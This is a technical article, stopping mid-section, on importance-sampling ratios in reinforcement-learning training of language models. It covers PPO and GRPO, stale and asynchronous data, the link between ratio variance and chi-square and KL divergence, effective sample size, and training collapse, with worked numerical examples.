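# Importance-sampling variance under policy divergence and its link to training collapse

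## What an importance ratio is and when training needs one

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution using samples from another. Each sample is weighted by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts, needs these weights when it trains a new version of the system on attempts made by an older or slightly different version. Most of the recent evidence on importance ratios comes from language models, which developers now widely train with reinforcement learning. The correction is exact on average, but in any one batch the ratios can vary so much that a few samples determine the update. Researchers have linked this variance to training runs in which performance suddenly collapses.

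### Policies, rewards and the policy gradient

A language model that answers maths problems writes each answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the problem and the text so far. In reinforcement learning, a rule like this, which turns a situation into probabilities over actions, is called a policy. The probability that policy π gives to the whole answer y to problem x is written π(y | x), and it equals the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

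A reward R(x, y) scores the answer. For maths, the reward can be simple. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other, with a mild penalty for answers close to the length limit. Training aims to raise the expected reward J, which is the average reward over problems and the answers the model would give to them.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, because there are far too many possible answers. Training therefore works from samples, using the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises J fastest:

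∇J = E_π[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here E_π is the average over answers that π generates, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of weight change that raises the log-probability of answer y fastest. We estimate the average by sampling answers, multiplying each answer's direction by its reward and taking the mean.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its average unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the answer it applies to. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the reason: ∇ log π averages to zero under π, since probabilities sum to one and some can rise only if others fall. Reward minus baseline is the advantage. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and the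 update makes the correct answers likelier and the wrong ones rarer. (The mean of eight does include each answer's own reward. That only shrinks the average gradient to seven eighths of its proper size, which the learning rate can absorb.)

### The identity and its condition

The policy gradient calls for answers from π, the learning policy. Suppose the answers came from another policy μ, the sampling policy. For any quantity f(y), multiplying and dividing by μ(y) gives

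E_π[ f(y) ] = Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y)) · f(y) = E_μ[ w(y) f(y) ]

where w(y) = π(y)/μ(y) is the importance ratio. With the advantage times ∇ log π in place of f, this becomes a recipe for the learning policy's gradient that uses only the sampling policy's answers.

The identity requires that μ(y) be above zero wherever π(y) is. If μ can never produce an answer, that answer never appears in the data, and no weight can correct for its absence. Language models give every token some probability, so the condition usually holds in theory, but sampling methods such as top-p can break it by giving zero probability to all but the most probable tokens. Answers that μ produces very rarely and π produces fairly often also cause trouble, because their ratios are enormous when they do appear.

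A problem with only two possible answers shows the arithmetic.

| Answer | Reward | Probability under μ | Probability under π | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The unweighted average reward of μ's answers is 0.5. Weighting each answer by its ratio gives 0.5 × 1.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 = 0.8, which is π's expected reward. The ratios average 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, as they do for any pair of policies that meets the condition, because Σ μ(y) · π(y)/μ(y) is the sum of π's probabilities. A mean ratio of 1 is therefore no sign that the policies agree. Their difference shows up in the variance of the ratios, which is 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.36 here and would be zero if the two policies were the same.

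### Token ratios, sequence ratios and KL divergence

A real response has hundreds or thousands of tokens. The token ratio compares the two policies on one token, given the text before it. The sequence ratio compares them on the whole response and equals the product of the token ratios. Software computes both from log-probabilities. The trainer can score every token of a finished response in a single parallel pass, while the generation software has to return the probability it used when it drew each token.

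The sequence ratio is the product of the token ratios, so small deviations from 1 compound quickly. If each of 1,000 tokens had a ratio of 1.01, the sequence ratio would be about 21,000. In practice some token ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel, but Han and Hu warn that the sequence ratio can still span several orders of magnitude over long records of a model working through a task.

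Many algorithms therefore weight each token by its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios together. These weights are less extreme than the product, but they correct only part of the mismatch. A token ratio adjusts for how often π would choose this token at this point, but not for how often π would have reached this point. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) justifies the shortcut as a first-order approximation. If each token ratio is written as 1 + δ and every δ is small, the product is close to 1 plus the sum of the δs. For example, two ratios of 1.1 multiply to 1.21, and the approximation gives 1.2. The approximation fails over a long response with larger δs.

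Practitioners usually track the distance between the policies with the KL divergence, an average log-ratio. It has two directions:

KL(π‖μ) = E_π[ log(π/μ) ] and KL(μ‖π) = E_μ[ log(μ/π) ]

Both KL divergences are zero only when the policies are identical, and otherwise they generally differ. In the two-answer example, KL(π‖μ) is about 0.193 and KL(μ‖π) about 0.223. Since training data come from μ, the easiest quantity to log is minus the mean log-ratio over the tokens in a batch, which estimates KL(μ‖π). Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) point out in *Prosperity before Collapse* that individual terms can be positive or negative, so large deviations offset one another and make the total deceptively small. A batch that happened to contain only answer A would even give a negative estimate, −0.47. Many runs also log a KL divergence from a reference policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning,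 which measures how much training has changed the model overall and is not directly related to the importance ratio.

### Where the ratio enters PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) alternates between collecting data and taking several passes of gradient steps over them. Its inventors at OpenAI, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had found that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient objective often led to "destructively large policy updates". PPO instead maximises the average over tokens of

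min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where r is the token ratio, A the advantage and ε a small number such as 0.2. The clip removes a token's gradient once its ratio has moved past the limit in the direction that the advantage favours. To estimate advantages, PPO trains a value model alongside the policy, a network that predicts the reward still to come.

For a language model, the value model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use a value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token of the answer gets the result as its advantage. In the example of eight attempts with two successes, the advantages become about 1.73 for the successes and −0.58 for the failures. GRPO keeps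 PPO's token ratio and clip.

In both algorithms, the ratio multiplies the gradient, which is the importance-sampling correction, and also triggers the clip. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates these two functions by writing out the gradient for one token. On fresh data, before the first update, every ratio is 1, so it neither changes the gradient nor triggers the clip. If a run makes only one update per batch before generating new data, the ratios are 1 at every update. The reinforcement-learning run in *DeepSeekMath* worked this way, so the ratio in the original GRPO experiment had nothing to correct for.

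### How the two policies come apart

Most training doesn't follow that pattern, partly because the trainer often makes several updates on one batch. It splits a large batch of responses into mini-batches and takes a gradient step on each. The first step uses data sampled from the current weights, but by the fourth step the weights have changed three times. Zheng, Zhao and Chen describe four updates per batch as a common configuration, with a staleness (the number of model updates between the sampling policy and the learning policy) of 0 to 3.

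Asynchronous training produces larger gaps because generation and training run at the same time on separate processors, so the trainer has already changed the weights that produced a response by the time it arrives. Piché and colleagues also replace the generator's weights in the middle of a response, so the early tokens of a long answer come from older weights than the late ones. Developers of released models have adopted this design. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully asynchronous system in which the sampling policy may change several times during one response, and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system that discards responses spanning more than a set number of policy versions. The token ratio still makes sense, provided the generator records each token's probability when drawing it.

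Training-inference mismatch makes the policy that generates text differ from the policy being trained, even when their weights are identical. A program built for fast generation, such as vLLM, produces the text, and another program computes the gradients. The two use different numerical routines and sometimes different precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The difference is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, because a tiny numerical change can send a token to different sub-networks.

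Zheng, Lin and colleagues factor the token ratio into a mismatch between the generator and trainer at the same weights, and staleness from later updates to the trainer. Suppose the generator drew a token with probability 0.50, the trainer computes 0.52 for it at the same weights, and after a few updates the trainer computes 0.65. The mismatch factor is 0.52/0.50 = 1.04, the staleness factor is 0.65/0.52 = 1.25, and the full ratio is their product, 1.30. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tracked both factors through short runs on small models and found that the mismatch stayed roughly constant while the staleness grew with the trainer's updates. Common implementations recompute the old probabilities with the trainer, which leaves only the staleness factor in the ratio, so anyone reading a training log should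 check which denominator it uses.

### Why practitioners accept stale data

Generating fresh data for every update would keep staleness at zero, but generation is the slow part of training. A trainer can process all the tokens of a response in parallel, whereas a generator has to produce them one at a time. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured generation at 50 to 76 per cent of the time per training step across their workloads. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports 64 to 82 per cent. A few long responses cause much of the delay, because a system that needs the whole batch has to wait for the longest one. In one *TAILROLL* workload, the median response had 77 tokens and the 99th percentile had 2,664.

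Piché and colleagues express learning speed as the reward gained per sample times the number of samples per second. Using stale data lowers the reward per sample but raises the number of samples per second. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, asynchronous training reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates per batch, although they partly estimated the conventional system's speed instead of timing it at full scale. When the conventional system made 64 updates per batch, training diverged.

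### What counts as training collapse

Training collapse is an abrupt, lasting fall in reward or accuracy during training, often with a spike in the size of the gradient or in the KL divergence between the two policies. A dip that the run recovers from within a few steps does not count. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a typical case while training a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths with a lag of ten updates. The KL divergence spiked, and training reward and accuracy on held-out problems dropped sharply.

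Slow learning is a separate problem from collapse. When Zheng, Zhao and Chen trained a model with GRPO on increasingly stale data, accuracy rose more slowly and levelled off lower, but it did not fall abruptly. When they removed the clip at a staleness of 256 updates, accuracy climbed well above that of the clipped run, at times matching training on fresh data, and then collapsed.

Entropy collapse is also distinct from training collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO tends to lower entropy steadily, until the model's answers converge and it stops exploring alternatives. Reward may keep rising while this happens, but once every answer in a group earns the same reward, all their advantages are zero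 and the model learns nothing from that group.

Some true collapses don't involve importance ratios either. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with one update per batch, so the ratio in the objective stayed at 1 and had zero variance. The run improved for a while, then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the lack of a trust region, since clipping based on the ratio has no effect when the ratio is always 1. Training-inference mismatch can't be ruled out as a contributor, because it wouldn't change a ratio fixed at 1.

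## Working out how much variance a given divergence produces

Two policies can look nearly identical on a training chart and still produce importance ratios with a variance in the thousands. An exact formula gives the variance when both distributions are known. Most runs record the KL divergence, which gives only a lower bound on the variance. How far the variance exceeds this bound depends on how the policies differ. Many slight disagreements can produce the same KL divergence as one drastic disagreement but a very different variance.

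### The ratio's variance is the chi-square divergence

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The ratio w = π/μ averages 1 over samples from μ, so

Var_μ(w) = E_μ[w²] − 1 = Σ μ(y) · (π(y)/μ(y))² − 1 = Σ π(y)²/μ(y) − 1

The chi-square divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It squares the difference in probability for each response, divides by the probability under μ, and adds up the results. Expanding the square gives

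χ²(π‖μ) = Σ (π(y) − μ(y))²/μ(y) = Σ π(y)²/μ(y) − 2 Σ π(y) + Σ μ(y) = Σ π(y)²/μ(y) − 1

because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. The two results are the same, so the variance of the importance ratio equals χ²(π‖μ). Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, prove the identity this way to explain why their method, which trains a language model partly on solutions from outside sources, avoids weighting those solutions by the plain ratio.

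Many papers write the same quantity with the order-2 Rényi divergence, D2 = log Σ π(y)²/μ(y), which turns the identity into

Var_μ(w) = χ²(π‖μ) = exp(D2) − 1

In the two-answer example from the previous section, the sum is 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 = 1.36, which gives the same variance of 0.36 and a D2 of about 0.31.

Because the formula divides by μ(y), it treats dropped and new responses differently. A response that π stops producing adds only μ(y) to the chi-square divergence, and μ(y) is never more than 1, whereas a response that π starts producing but μ almost never produced adds roughly π(y)²/μ(y), which has no upper limit. Learning to avoid bad answers therefore adds little variance compared with finding new ones.

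### KL divergence sets a lower bound

The sum Σ π²/μ is also the average ratio over responses drawn from π, since it equals Σ π(y) · w(y). Jensen's inequality says that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Writing w as exp(log w) and applying the inequality gives

1 + Var_μ(w) = E_π[exp(log w)] ≥ exp(E_π[log w]) = exp(KL(π‖μ))

The variance is therefore at least exp(KL(π‖μ)) − 1. It equals this bound only if every response π can produce has the same ratio. In the two-answer example, the bound is exp(0.193) − 1 = 0.21, and the true variance is 0.36. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) gives the same relation in the form KL ≤ D2 ≤ χ².

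For a small update, the true variance is about twice the KL divergence. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) shows that for such updates both D2 and KL are proportional to the square of the change in the model's weights, measured with the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly each weight affects the policy's probabilities. D2 is twice the KL, and when D2 is small it nearly equals the variance. So a KL divergence of 0.0005 on a single token gives a variance of about 0.001. Doubling the update quadruples both.

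For larger changes, the variance grows exponentially with the divergence. In continuous control, where an action is a number such as the force on a joint, policies often draw actions from a normal distribution. If μ has mean 0 and π has mean d, both with variance 1, the ratio for an action a is w = exp(d·a − d²/2). The average of exp(k·a) under μ is exp(k²/2), so the average of w² is exp(−d²) · exp(2d²) = exp(d²). The KL divergence is d²/2, so the average of w² is the exponential of twice the KL divergence.

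| Difference in means, d | KL(π‖μ) | Lower bound on variance, exp(KL) − 1 | True variance, exp(d²) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 54 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 89 | 8,100 |

Widening the policy's distribution can increase the ratio's variance more than shifting it does. Metelli and colleagues derive the ratio's distribution for two normal policies and find that it has a heavy tail whenever π is wider than μ. The ratio's variance is finite only while π's variance is less than twice μ's. (Their main text gives the looser condition σ_P < 2σ_Q, but the formula in their appendix requires σ_P² < 2σ_Q².) When the means are equal and π's variance is exactly twice μ's, the KL divergence is only 0.15, but the ratio's variance is infinite.

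A language model has a finite vocabulary and a length limit, so its ratio variance stays finite as long as μ gives every response some probability. It can still be far above the KL bound. Take an event with probability 0.01 under π and 0.000001 under μ, such as a phrase that the model has only just learned to use. Its ratio is 10,000, and everything else has a ratio of 0.99. Then

KL(π‖μ) = 0.01 · log(10,000) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08

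χ²(π‖μ) = 0.01²/0.000001 + 0.99²/0.999999 − 1 ≈ 100

The lower bound is 0.086, less than a thousandth of the actual variance. KL takes the logarithm of the ratio before averaging, which turns 10,000 into 9.2, whereas the variance squares the ratio. Dong and colleagues remark that a large value of one divergence typically implies a large value of the other. By Jensen's inequality, a large KL(π‖μ) guarantees a large variance, but the example shows that the variance can also be large when KL(π‖μ) is small.

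The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The bound uses KL(π‖μ), but the easiest estimate to log is of KL(μ‖π). Suppose μ gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and π gives one of them a probability of one in a billion. KL(μ‖π) is then about 9.7. Using that number in the bound would imply a variance of at least 16,000, but the true variance is 1. The two directions nearly agree when the policies are close, so confusing them does harm mainly when the policies have diverged, and those are the runs people most want to diagnose.

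### How the variance grows with response length

If the token ratios are independent, the average squared sequence ratio is the product of the average squared token ratios. With the same chi-square divergence at each of T tokens,

Var_μ(w) = (1 + χ²_token)^T − 1

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the D2 of the whole response is the sum of the token D2s. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states this additivity for independent distributions in general. KL divergence adds up in the same way. The table assumes a per-token chi-square divergence of 0.001 and a per-token KL of 0.0005.

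| Tokens | KL of the whole response | Lower bound on variance | True variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.7 |
| 8,000 | 4 | 54 | 3,000 |
| 32,000 | 16 | 9 million | 8 × 10¹³ |

A per-token chi-square divergence of 0.001 is small. The standard deviation of the token ratio is its square root, about 0.03, so a typical token's probability has changed by around 3 per cent. Keeping the variance of the sequence ratio below 1 at 8,000 tokens would require a per-token chi-square divergence under 0.00009, or typical changes of less than 1 per cent.

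Readers of a training log therefore need to know whether the reported KL divergence is an average per token or a total per response. If it is a per-token average, a reasonable first estimate of the variance of the sequence ratio, for small, evenly spread changes, is exp(2 × length × per-token KL) − 1. Because this estimate grows exponentially with response length, a setting that was harmless on short answers can fail once the model begins to write long ones, even if the per-token KL has not changed.

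Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem the curse of the horizon, where the horizon is the number of steps in a task. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to language models, where the product runs over thousands of tokens.

### What dependence between tokens changes

Token ratios in real text are not independent, because each depends on the text so far. The policies may agree closely after one opening and differ sharply after another.

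The lower bound on the variance, exp(KL(π‖μ)) − 1, holds however the tokens depend on one another. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the per-token KL divergences, provided each is averaged over prefixes sampled from π.

The product formula for the variance no longer holds, because the exact calculation weights the divergence at a later token by the squared ratio of the text leading up to it. Disagreements therefore count for more when they come after text that π favours. Suppose the first token is a choice between A and B with ratios 1.6 and 0.4, as in the two-answer example, and the rest of the response multiplies the average squared ratio by 10 after one of these tokens and by 1 after the other. If the factor of 10 follows A, the average squared ratio for the whole response is 0.5 × 1.6² × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4² × 1 = 12.9. If it follows B, the average is 0.5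 × 1.6² × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4² × 10 = 2.1.

Uneven divergence across prompts has a larger effect. Suppose the policies agree completely on half the prompts and have a per-token chi-square divergence of 0.002 on the other half. The average divergence is 0.001, the same as in the table. At 8,000 tokens, the second half has a variance of about 8.7 million, so the overall average is about 4.4 million instead of 3,000. A few difficult prompts can therefore account for nearly all the variance in a run whose average divergence looks acceptable.

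Metelli and colleagues give an upper bound that allows for dependence, which is exp(D2) in the state where the policies differ most, raised to the power of the number of steps. They call this bound extremely conservative because it assumes the worst state at every step. They instead multiply exp(D2) over the states each sampled trajectory visited, then average over trajectories. This estimate captures the unevenness across prompts but not the weighting by earlier ratios, so it gives 1.36 × 5.5 = 7.5 for both versions of the A-or-B example. For a language model, it also needs both policies' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, whereas the usual token ratio needs only their probabilities for the sampled token.

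### Why most weights are near zero and a few are huge

The logarithm of the sequence ratio is a sum of many small terms, one per token. Such sums tend towards a normal distribution, even with some dependence between the terms, so the ratio is approximately log-normal. Call the variance of the log-ratio s². The ratio must average 1 under μ, so the mean of the log-ratio is −s²/2. The variance of the ratio is then exp(s²) − 1, the same formula as for the shifted normal policies with s in place of d.

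For a response of 8,000 tokens, each with a chi-square divergence of 0.001, s² is about 8. The median ratio is exp(−4), or 0.018, although the mean is 1. About 92 per cent of responses have a ratio below 1. Half of the total weight comes from the roughly one response in 430 with a ratio above 55.

The variance depends on even rarer responses, because it squares the ratios. Half of the average squared ratio comes from responses with ratios above about 160,000, which the sampling policy produces about once in 130 million attempts. In a typical batch of 1,000 responses, the largest ratio is about 150, and that one response has around a fifth of the batch's total weight. The variance calculated from such a batch is typically a few tens, while the true value is 3,000. Averaging over many batches doesn't correct this underestimate until one of them happens to include an extremely large ratio.

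The rare-event example behaves the same way. A batch of 1,000 samples has about one chance in 1,000 of containing the event. If the event is absent, every ratio is 0.99 and the measured variance is exactly zero. If it occurs once, that sample holds 91 per cent of the weight and the measured variance is about 100,000. Both measurements are far from the true variance of 100.

The log-normal approximation is least accurate in the far tail, which matters most for the variance. A single token whose probability has risen ten-thousandfold is enough to invalidate it. Its estimates for the bulk of the weights are therefore more reliable than its estimate of the variance.

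Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, demonstrated the underestimate in a simulation. They drew the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and weighted the draws to represent a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. They then estimated the average ratio, whose true value is exactly 1. As the sample grew from one draw to a million, the standard error calculated from the data stayed fairly small, even at sample sizes where the estimate was still badly wrong. This happened because the fair coin rarely produces the draws with large ratios. A typical draw of 50 heads has a ratio of 0.00016. A draw of 70 heads, typical of the biased coin, has a ratio of about 3,700, but the fair coin produces 70 or more heads only about once in 25,000 draws.

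They also proved that, for any tolerance, there is a fixed sample size by which the calculated variance is very likely to fall below the tolerance, whatever the two distributions are. Because the check eventually passes even for hopeless problems, a small calculated variance is necessary for a good estimate but not sufficient. The theorem's sample sizes are impractically large (up to about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the coin simulation is the better guide to practice.

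### How many samples importance sampling needs

In their main theorem, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that roughly exp(KL(π‖μ)) samples are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling, provided that the log-ratio stays close to its average for samples from π. This is because a typical response from π has a log-ratio near KL(π‖μ), so it is about exp(KL(π‖μ)) times less likely under μ than under π. A batch with far fewer samples probably contains no responses typical of π.

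In full, let L = KL(π‖μ) and let f be the function whose average we want. With n = exp(L + t) samples, the average absolute error is at most

‖f‖ · ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √P_π(log w > L + t/2) )

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under π and t is at least zero. With n = exp(L − t) samples, the probability that the mean ratio reaches 1 − δ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P_π(log w ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ)

for any δ between 0 and 1. Below the threshold, then, the weights in most batches average well under 1, even though their expected value is exactly 1. The rare batch with an enormous weight makes up the difference.

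In the coin simulation, the KL divergence is 8.2, which gives a sample size of about 3,700. The variance-based sample size, exp(D2), is 2.8 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis conclude that variance is a poor measure of accuracy when the ratios have long tails.

Their count is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The first term of the error bound falls to 0.1 only when n is 10,000 times exp(L), and they say they did not try to find the tightest constants. The count also assumes that the log-ratio is concentrated, which is fair for very long responses but not at moderate divergences. In the 8,000-token example, L is 4, which suggests 55 samples, but the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 2.8. Shifting the log-ratio by one standard deviation either way gives a count anywhere from 3 to about 900. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) makes a similar point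 about how people cite the theorem, noting that the abstract gives only the threshold and that the actual bounds are more precise.

The required number of samples also changes when the quantity to be estimated is the probability of a rare event. To estimate it to within a given percentage, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace π in the formula with π restricted to the event. This matters for training with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, because the expected reward is then the probability of a correct answer. Suppose the event with probability 0.01 under π and 0.000001 under μ is the only way to solve a problem. The KL divergence between the full policies is 0.08, so by the first formula, about one sample is enough. Restricting π to the event raises the divergence to at least log(1,000,000) = 13.8, which requires about a million samples. Both results are correct, because almost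 any batch gives a good estimate if f ignores the event, while a batch without the event gives no information about the event's probability under π.

A sample size based on the variance still offers a guarantee that one based on the KL divergence doesn't. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews bounds on the mean squared error and shows that a sample much larger than the average squared ratio, exp(D2), is always sufficient when f is bounded. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) covers the case where the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is finite. The mean squared error is then infinite even for a constant f, but the average absolute error can be moderate once the sample exceeds roughly exp(KL).

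For someone estimating a single average, the second view is often the sensible one, because a disastrous batch is so rare that it will probably never occur. But a training run makes thousands of updates, each from a new batch, and every update changes the policy that the next one starts from. With 1,000 samples per update, a sample with probability one in a million appears about once in 1,000 updates, and its weight of 10,000 enters the gradient unless something limits it. Most updates may be accurate, as the KL count suggests, but a rare update like this one can still damage the policy.

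### From the ratio's variance to the estimate's variance

Training uses the ratio multiplied by something else, such as the reward or the advantage times a gradient. Metelli and colleagues bound the variance of the resulting average. If N samples are independent and f never exceeds M in absolute value, then

Var( (1/N) Σ w(y_i) f(y_i) ) ≤ M² · exp(D2) / N

The proof starts from the fact that the variance of an average of N independent terms is the variance of one term divided by N. The variance of one term is at most that term's expected square, E_μ[w² f²]. Replacing f² with its largest value, M², gives the upper bound M² · E_μ[w²], which equals M² · exp(D2).

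When the policies are identical, exp(D2) is 1 and the bound is M²/N, the usual bound for fresh data. Divergence therefore has the same effect on the bound as shrinking the batch from N to N/exp(D2), which is the theoretical version of the effective sample size. For rewards between −1 and 1 and a batch of 1,000 responses, fresh data give a standard error of at most 0.03. At 1,000 tokens with the table's divergence, exp(D2) is 2.7 and the limit rises to 0.05. At 8,000 tokens the limit is 1.7, larger than any possible reward. Guaranteeing a standard error of at most 0.1 at that length would take about 300,000 responses.

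Metelli and colleagues turn this into a lower confidence limit on the new policy's performance, which their training algorithm maximises instead of the raw estimate. At 90 per cent confidence, the limit is 3M√(exp(D2)/N) below the estimate. For rewards between −1 and 1 and 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each, this gap is 0.16. With responses of 8,000 tokens, it is about 5, which is too large for the limit to be useful.

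The bound covers the worst case, and the actual variance can be much lower. The exact variance for one sample is E_π[w f²] − (E_π[f])², so a huge ratio adds little variance if f is near zero for that response. In the two-answer example with the reward as f, the variance per sample is 0.64, compared with a bound of 1.36 and a variance of 0.16 for fresh data. Subtracting a baseline of 0.8 from the reward cuts it to 0.10, lower than for fresh data, without changing any ratio. Variance in the ratios therefore makes a noisy gradient possible, but how noisy it is depends on the advantages and gradients of the responses with large ratios. For the bound to apply to a gradient, M would have to limit the size of the advantage times ∇ log π, which for a whole response can grow with its length.

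### A measurement on a language model

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures log-ratios between two policies that are much further apart than in ordinary stale training. The model attempts a problem, receives a written critique and tries again. The goal is to train it to produce the improved second attempt from the problem alone. The sampling policy is therefore the model with its first attempt and the critique in the prompt, and the learning policy is the same model without them. This difference in prompts makes the policies diverge even when their weights are identical.

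On problems from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, the log-ratio averaged 142.16 per response and 0.1288 per token, with a per-token standard deviation of 0.5506. Dividing the first average by the second suggests responses of about 1,100 tokens. Under the log-normal model, the mean log-ratio should be half the variance in size, or 0.15 per token, not far from the measured 0.13.

Song and colleagues do not state which policy is in the numerator or which one generated the responses. If the figure is the average of log(μ/π) over second attempts, it estimates KL(μ‖π), and a typical importance ratio is around 10⁻⁶². If it estimates KL(π‖μ) instead, the variance is above 10⁶¹ by Jensen's inequality. No batch could be large enough in either case, and Song and colleagues conclude that weighting whole responses is infeasible. The per-token average is about 250 times the KL of 0.0005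 assumed in the table above, so the measurement shows how extreme sequence ratios can become when a critique makes the policies diverge, not how much variance a few updates of staleness would cause.

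## Measuring weight concentration and gradient noise in a batch

Only one batch is available at each training step. The importance ratios in that batch show how much of the total weight falls on a few responses, but gradient noise also depends on the advantages and on the size of each response's gradient.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) converts a set of unequal weights into a roughly equivalent number of equal ones:

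ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The ESS is B when all B weights in a batch are equal, and close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. Dividing the ESS by B gives the ESS ratio, which can be compared across batches of different sizes.

Suppose a batch has eight responses with sequence ratios of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 20. The weights add up to 26 and their squares to 406.2, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 26²/406.2, or about 1.7 out of 8. The response with the ratio of 20 has 77 per cent of the total weight. The other seven alone have an ESS of 5.8.

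The same formula equals B/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Since the true mean of the ratio is 1, CV² estimates the ratio's variance. The ESS therefore estimates B/exp(D2), the equivalent batch size from the previous section.

A low ESS ratio doesn't always come from stale data. For a run with tool use and responses of up to 12,288 tokens, Huang and colleagues use 0.55 as the reference value for training without lag. They attribute such values to differences between the generation and training software and to the limited number of samples. For maths problems with responses of up to 2,048 tokens, their reference value is 1.0. An ESS ratio of 0.5 would be nearly normal in the tool-use run but a steep fall in the maths run, so it makes sense to measure a baseline on a few fresh batches first.

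Huang and colleagues also calculate the ESS from the raw ratios, although they cap the ratios at 8 for training. In the eight-weight batch, this cap would raise the ESS from 1.7 to 2.8. The raw ESS reflects how far the policies have diverged, while the capped ESS reflects how concentrated the weights in the update are. The ESS in a training log should be labeled as raw or capped.

### Why gradient variance scales as 1/ESS

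Let g_i be the gradient contribution of response i before weighting, and let the weighted average be ĝ = Σ w_i g_i / Σ w_i. Suppose that the weights are fixed numbers and that the g_i are independent with the same variance, Var(g). The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, so

Var(ĝ) = Σ w_i² Var(g) / (Σ w_i)² = Var(g)/ESS

With equal weights, the variance for eight responses would be Var(g)/8. With the weights above it is Var(g)/1.7, which is 4.8 times as large.

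Many training objectives divide by B instead of the sum of the weights. The variance is then Σ w_i² Var(g)/B², which in this batch is 51 times the equal-weight value. ESS doesn't reflect this difference because it stays the same when every weight is multiplied by the same number. The mean ratio is 3.25, so dividing by 8 instead of 26 makes the gradient 3.25 times as large and its variance 10.6 times as large.

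Real weights are not fixed numbers, because each one depends on the response it multiplies. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstruct the derivation for random weights, which the statistician Kong had only partly written down in 1992. For a large batch, with ḡ as the true gradient,

Var(ĝ) ≈ E_μ[ w² ‖g − ḡ‖² ] / B = E_π[ w ‖g − ḡ‖² ] / B

If w is unrelated to ‖g − ḡ‖² for responses drawn from π, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The average of w under π is 1 + Var_μ(w), which gives

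Var(ĝ) ≈ (1 + Var_μ(w)) · Var_π(g) / B ≈ Var_π(g)/ESS

This step drops the covariance between the ratio and the squared distance of the gradient from its mean. The true noise is higher than 1/ESS implies if responses with large ratios have gradients far from the mean, and lower if their gradients are close to it.

### When ratios and gradients are related

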